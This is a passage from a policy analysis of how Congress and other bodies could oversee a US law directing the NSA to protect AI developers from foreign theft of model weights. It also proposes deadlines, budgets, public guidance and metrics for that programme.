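Informal restrictions could also harm smaller firms. Grubbs suspects that companies such as Google and Oracle will negotiate access to AI models with fewer limits on cryptography, while start-ups and independent researchers will have to use the restricted versions. He hasn't shown that this is happening, but large companies have lawyers in Washington and regular meetings with officials, and a competitor would find it very hard to discover or challenge a secret exemption. Publishing the conditions for an exemption would be an easy remedy.

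### Developers that publish their weights

Meta, Nvidia and other American developers have published the weights of some of their models. Once anyone can download a model, a spy has no reason to steal it and the NSA can't do much to protect it. The developer still needs protection before release, because someone could plant a backdoor in the training data or steal an unpublished method. After release, the developer can publish a cryptographic fingerprint so users can check whether anyone has altered their copy.

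These developers have more to lose from restrictions than from a mandate to prevent theft. If the government wanted to stop users from finding weaknesses in encryption, Anthropic could block such requests on its own servers. A developer that had published its model's weights couldn't do this, since users run the model on their own computers and can remove its safeguards. A rule requiring effective limits could therefore amount to a ban on such developers publishing any model that was very good at mathematics. American researchers might then turn to freely downloadable Chinese models.

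Section 701's ban on setting standards for deployment would help here, because publishing weights is a way of deploying a model. But the ban would apply only to the pilot, and a separate security law could still require every developer to keep its weights secret. Congress could avoid accidentally banning publication by requiring developers to protect a model's weights only until they decide to publish them. It would then have to debate openly whether some models are too dangerous to publish.

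## Who would check that the duty is carried out?

An agency could neglect a duty to protect AI developers without attracting much attention. Most of the work would be secret, and a theft that the agency failed to prevent might never be discovered. Section 6601 also requires so little of the NSA that noncompliance would be hard to spot. Several bodies could investigate, but most can only report what they find.

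### The intelligence committees

The House and Senate intelligence committees are in the best position to check. The law requires agencies to keep them "fully and currently informed", so members can read classified guidance, question the NSA's Director in private and ask which developers have received help. They can issue subpoenas, but withholding money is often more effective. For example, the defence act that contains section 6601 withheld a quarter of the travel budget for the Defense Secretary's office until his department gave Congress videos of military strikes on boats and some overdue reports.

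But the committees don't always know what to ask about. In the Senate Intelligence Committee's August report, Chairman Tom Cotton and four other Republicans complain that President Biden's Director of National Intelligence didn't notify Congress of any changes in intelligence support to Israel. S. 4615, the committee's 2027 bill, would require notice within 15 days of a decision to reduce such support. Congress could copy this rule for AI developers, so members would find out if the NSA stopped warning a company that had quarrelled with the Pentagon.

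Members may also struggle to see what the agencies spend. The House's 2027 bill describes the amount of intelligence funding missing from budget documents as "significant", Federal News Network reported. Only one intelligence agency has ever had a clean audit, although Congress has required audited accounts since 2014. The bill would make agencies report the full cost of each programme, and the House Intelligence Committee says it would bar them from hiding financial information from the two committees. Members could then see how much the NSA was spending on protecting developers.

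Senators disagree about whether S. 4615 would improve oversight. Ron Wyden calls it a "dramatic retreat", while Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said in the committee's May announcement that the bill would provide "meaningful oversight". One of Wyden's objections is that the Senate would no longer confirm the director of the National Counterintelligence and Security Center. The committee wants the director to help organise briefings for AI vendors, so senators would lose a chance to question a nominee about those briefings in public.

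Most of the AI reports that the bill would require are about the agencies' own use of AI. The Director of National Intelligence would have to report every 180 days on new ways that agencies might use AI, whereas the NSA would report only once on its three-year pilot for sharing intelligence with companies. The bill would also repeal a reporting requirement on protecting the privacy and civil rights of Chinese Americans, which could have helped members of Congress judge the vetting of developers' staff. The committee considers the requirements it would repeal unnecessary, outdated or duplicative.

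Secrecy also limits what a worried member can do. Wyden filed two amendments about activities in the bill's classified annex, but Cotton ruled that they had missed the deadline, and the committee upheld his ruling 9 to 8. Wyden and Martin Heinrich, another Democrat, then published their objections but could not tell the public what the activities were.

### Inspectors general

The NSA has its own inspector general, whose staff can read the agency's records and interview its employees. They could check whether the AI Security Center had written the guidance and count the warnings that never reached a company. The inspector general can also subpoena documents from outside the government, but can only recommend that the Director act.

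The Defense Department's inspector general covers the NSA too. The Defense Secretary can stop that office from investigating sensitive intelligence matters, but must then tell Congress. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the department's inspector general and more than a dozen others without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A federal judge later ruled that he had broken the law, but didn't reinstate them. An inspector general who could be dismissed without notice may be slower to criticise a project that the president likes.

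The House bill would give the inspector general for the whole intelligence community, Christopher Fox, the same law enforcement powers as inspectors general in cabinet departments. Fox argues that an office with such powers could have found past intelligence abuses sooner and preserved the evidence. That is plausible for fraud or destroyed records. The powers would be less useful against an agency that was merely slow to write guidance, because that isn't a crime.

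An inspector general may depend on an insider to point out a problem. For example, an NSA analyst who notices that warnings to developers sit unread for weeks can report this to the inspector general or the intelligence committees. S. 4615 would require inspectors general to tell the analyst within seven days how to contact the committees securely. Wyden's amendment for wider whistleblower protections lost 8 to 9, with every Republican against it.

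### The auditors and the privacy board

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, usually publishes its reports. It can normally sue an agency that withholds records, but not if the records relate to an activity the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. The GAO therefore depends on the NSA's cooperation and on requests from Congress. In 2008 the GAO's head told senators that his staff still had office space at the NSA but didn't use it, because nobody was asking them to do work there.

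The committees could easily ask the GAO to audit the help that developers receive. The Senate Intelligence Committee has already ordered a similar GAO audit of visa vetting, with a briefing within 180 days. But the GAO can't make agencies follow its advice. The committee says the Director of National Intelligence's office has adopted many, but not all, of the GAO's recommendations on security clearances.

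The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board can read secret records, interview officials and ask the Attorney General to subpoena outsiders. But its main legal job is to review efforts against terrorism, so a programme against Chinese spies may fall outside its remit. It would also be looking for harm to privacy, so it might find no fault with an agency that did nothing to protect developers.

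The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. President Trump's dismissals in January 2025 left it with one member. James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, writes that Trump fired two of the members without cause, and their case was still in court in November. It is unclear whether the board has regained a quorum. Congress shouldn't rely on the board to supervise a new programme until it has a quorum, and would also need to widen its remit.

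### Could a company or citizen sue?

A federal law lets people ask a court to compel action that an agency has "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". In 2004 the Supreme Court decided that courts can compel only a specific step that a law requires. Environmental groups had sued to make the government do more to protect wild land in Utah from off-road vehicles. They lost because the law they relied on set a broad goal and let the government choose how to meet it.

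A duty to "protect AI developers from foreign spies" would probably fail the same test. A duty to publish guidance is more specific, so a lawsuit over section 6601 has some chance of succeeding, but it would face several problems.

Section 6601 has no deadline, so a judge would have to decide whether the NSA's delay was unreasonable, and judges often give agencies years to act. The NSA might also argue that it has already shared classified guidance with the companies its Director considered appropriate. A judge would be reluctant to question that choice.

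The person suing must also have standing, which means showing a real or imminent injury that the agency caused and the court could fix. A developer would have to argue that it is likely to lose its model weights because the agency didn't provide a document that the developer would be free to ignore. An ordinary citizen, who is further from the harm, would find standing even harder to show. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers, journalists and others lacked standing to challenge section 702 surveillance because their fear that the government would intercept their messages was too speculative.

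Even a developer that won in court might not gain much, because the court could order the NSA to finish the guidance but couldn't dictate what it should say. Suing for damages after a theft would also be difficult, because the government is generally immune from claims over decisions that involve policy judgement, such as whether a warning is worth the risk to a secret source.

A statutory deadline would help developers in court, because a judge has less room to excuse an agency that has missed a date set by Congress. But the deadlines in H.R. 3919, the 2025 House bill for an AI Security Playbook, were for reports to Congress, and in 1988 a federal appeals court held that it was up to Congress to judge whether such reports were good enough. To give developers a better chance, Congress would have to set a deadline for publishing the guidance.

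### What journalists can find out

Journalists can't compel anyone to talk. They can request records under the Freedom of Information Act, but a 1959 law lets the NSA withhold almost anything about its activities. After Google sought the agency's help against Chinese hackers in 2010, a privacy group requested records of the relationship. The NSA refused to say whether any existed, and an appeals court upheld the refusal in 2012. A reporter who asked which AI developers the NSA had helped would probably get the same answer.

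Leaks and interviews with companies can be a better check. In December 2026, the NSA publicly described its work with developers two days after Axios reported on the pause in encryption research. But a dramatic request to stop research is much more likely to leak than the fact that an agency did very little for a year. Developers may also keep quiet about poor service from an agency whose goodwill they need.

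### Five things to put in the law

Outside checks are weak, so it matters a lot how Congress writes the duty. The table shows how the law and two of the proposals do on five tests.

| | Section 6601 (law) | H.R. 3919 (2025 House bill) | Section 701 pilot (2027 Senate bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | None | Reports after 90 and 270 days | Start within 180 days, and report at least 90 days before the end |
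| Named official | NSA Director | NSA Director | NSA Director |
| Public version | Only if the Director chooses | Required | An unclassified report to the committees, which nobody has to publish |
| Dedicated budget | None | None | None |
| Evaluation | None | None | By the NSA itself |

All three measures name the NSA's Director, so the committees know whom to summon. A duty given to "the intelligence community" would let each agency blame another. H.R. 3919 also referred to the AI Security Center "or successor office". Section 701 leaves out that phrase, which would be useful now that the center has a new name.

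A public version of the advice lets independent engineers judge whether it is any good. Members of Congress can read a classified document, but few of them could spot a bad recommendation about protecting a training cluster. H.R. 3919 does the most to allow review by independent engineers.

None of the three sets aside money in its public text. If the NSA has to pay for the work from its general budget, the Director can reasonably tell Congress that other duties came first. A separate budget line would remove much of that excuse and would show whether the agency spent the money on something else.

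The evaluation in section 701 is better than nothing, but the NSA would be evaluating its own pilot and advising on whether to extend it. The report would also come late. If the pilot ran from June 2027 to June 2030, the report would be due in March 2030. Congress usually passes its intelligence bill in December, so the pilot could lapse six months before Congress acted on the findings. A report after 18 months would leave time to fix problems. The drafters also need to correct a cross-reference, because the report's deadline refers to the paragraph on choosing participants instead of the one on the pilot's length.

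Congress could give the evaluation to inspectors general. The 2015 sharing act already requires the inspectors general of several departments to report jointly every two years on how agencies share cyber threat information. The Senate committee's request for counterintelligence briefings also needs oversight. It sets no deadline for the strategy and asks for no report on the results, although the same document gives officials 180 days to report on foreign scam centres.

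### The advisory committee exemption

H.R. 3919 would have made it harder for the public to check the NSA's work on the playbook. The Federal Advisory Committee Act generally requires an agency that seeks collective advice from a group of outsiders to announce the meetings, open them to the public, keep minutes and choose members with a fair balance of views. The bill would have exempted the NSA from these rules in all its talks with developers and researchers for the playbook.

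Some secrecy was reasonable, because developers wouldn't describe their weak points in public. Without the exemption, NSA lawyers might also have avoided useful roundtables for fear of accidentally creating an advisory committee.

But the exemption was broader than this required. Interviews with individual experts and visits to data centres don't usually count as advisory committees, and the act lets agencies close meetings that would reveal classified information or trade secrets. The exemption would mainly have removed the public record of who took part. Three large developers could have persuaded the NSA to recommend controls that only they could afford, and smaller companies might not have known about the meeting. Congress could keep the discussions private but require the NSA to publish the participants' names, the dates and a short summary.

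Section 6601 has no such exemption. The NSA can still consult companies one at a time, but if it set up a standing panel of developers to give joint advice on the guidance, the act would probably apply.

### Measuring thefts that didn't happen

If nobody steals a developer's weights in 2027, the NSA may have protected them well, or no one may have tried. The number of known intrusions is also hard to interpret, because better monitoring finds more of them. It makes more sense to measure things that should make theft harder.

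One measure is the time from warning to fix. It should be split into the time the NSA takes to release a warning and the time the company takes to act on it, so that it is clear which of them caused a delay. The slowest cases need separate attention because averages can mislead. If a developer fixes nine problems within a day and the tenth after 60 days, the median is at most one day, but a thief could have used the tenth for two months.

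The share of warnings that were new to the company would show whether the NSA was adding anything. If 10 out of 40 warnings to AI developers were new, that would look considerably better than the Defense Department's 2011 pilot, where only two out of 52 cases were. But an agency could raise this percentage by holding back warnings the company might already have, so it should also report the number of new warnings. Warnings that confirm what a company already knows have some value too, since it may take a suspicious address more seriously once it knows that a state is behind it.

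The agency should also record its decisions not to send a warning. Since 2015 a directive has required intelligence agencies to warn people whom someone is planning to kill, seriously injure or kidnap, with some exceptions, and to document their decisions. A similar record for planned thefts of AI technology would let an inspector general check whether the agency had good reasons not to warn.

Simulated attacks probably give the best evidence. Testers could try to copy a dummy file as large as the real weights, and record how far they got and how long the defenders took to notice. Repeating the exercise each year with equally skilled testers would show whether a developer's security was improving, though it might have improved without the NSA's help.

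With smaller companies, the NSA could tell the two explanations apart by choosing at random which ones get help first. Suppose that 10 of 20 start-ups receive help, and a year later testers manage to copy the dummy file at three of those 10 and at seven of the other 10. This would be weak evidence that the help worked, because if it had made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 18 per cent of the time. A trial with more companies, or several tests of each, would be more convincing. There are too few frontier developers to run such a trial on them alone.

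### Figures that are safe to publish

The NSA could publish yearly figures without much risk, including the number of warnings, the share that were new, the typical and slowest delivery times, and how often defenders caught the testers. It should leave out company names, the countries behind the attacks and the methods that worked. If the figures were broken down by country, a foreign service that saw warnings about its hackers suddenly rise might guess that the NSA had found a way into its communications.

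Totals can still reveal a single company's figures when few companies take part. If four developers reported 12 intrusions in total, and three of them found that they had six combined, they would know that the fourth also had six. The agency could publish ranges instead of exact numbers, or combine developers' figures with those of their cloud providers and other suppliers. It could also wait a year before publishing the results of simulated attacks, to give companies time to fix the weaknesses.

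Intelligence agencies already publish figures on work more sensitive than warning AI companies. Since 2014 the Director of National Intelligence has released yearly statistics on surveillance, including the estimated number of foreigners agencies target under section 702. A foreign spy would probably learn less from a yearly count of warnings to AI companies than from those statistics.
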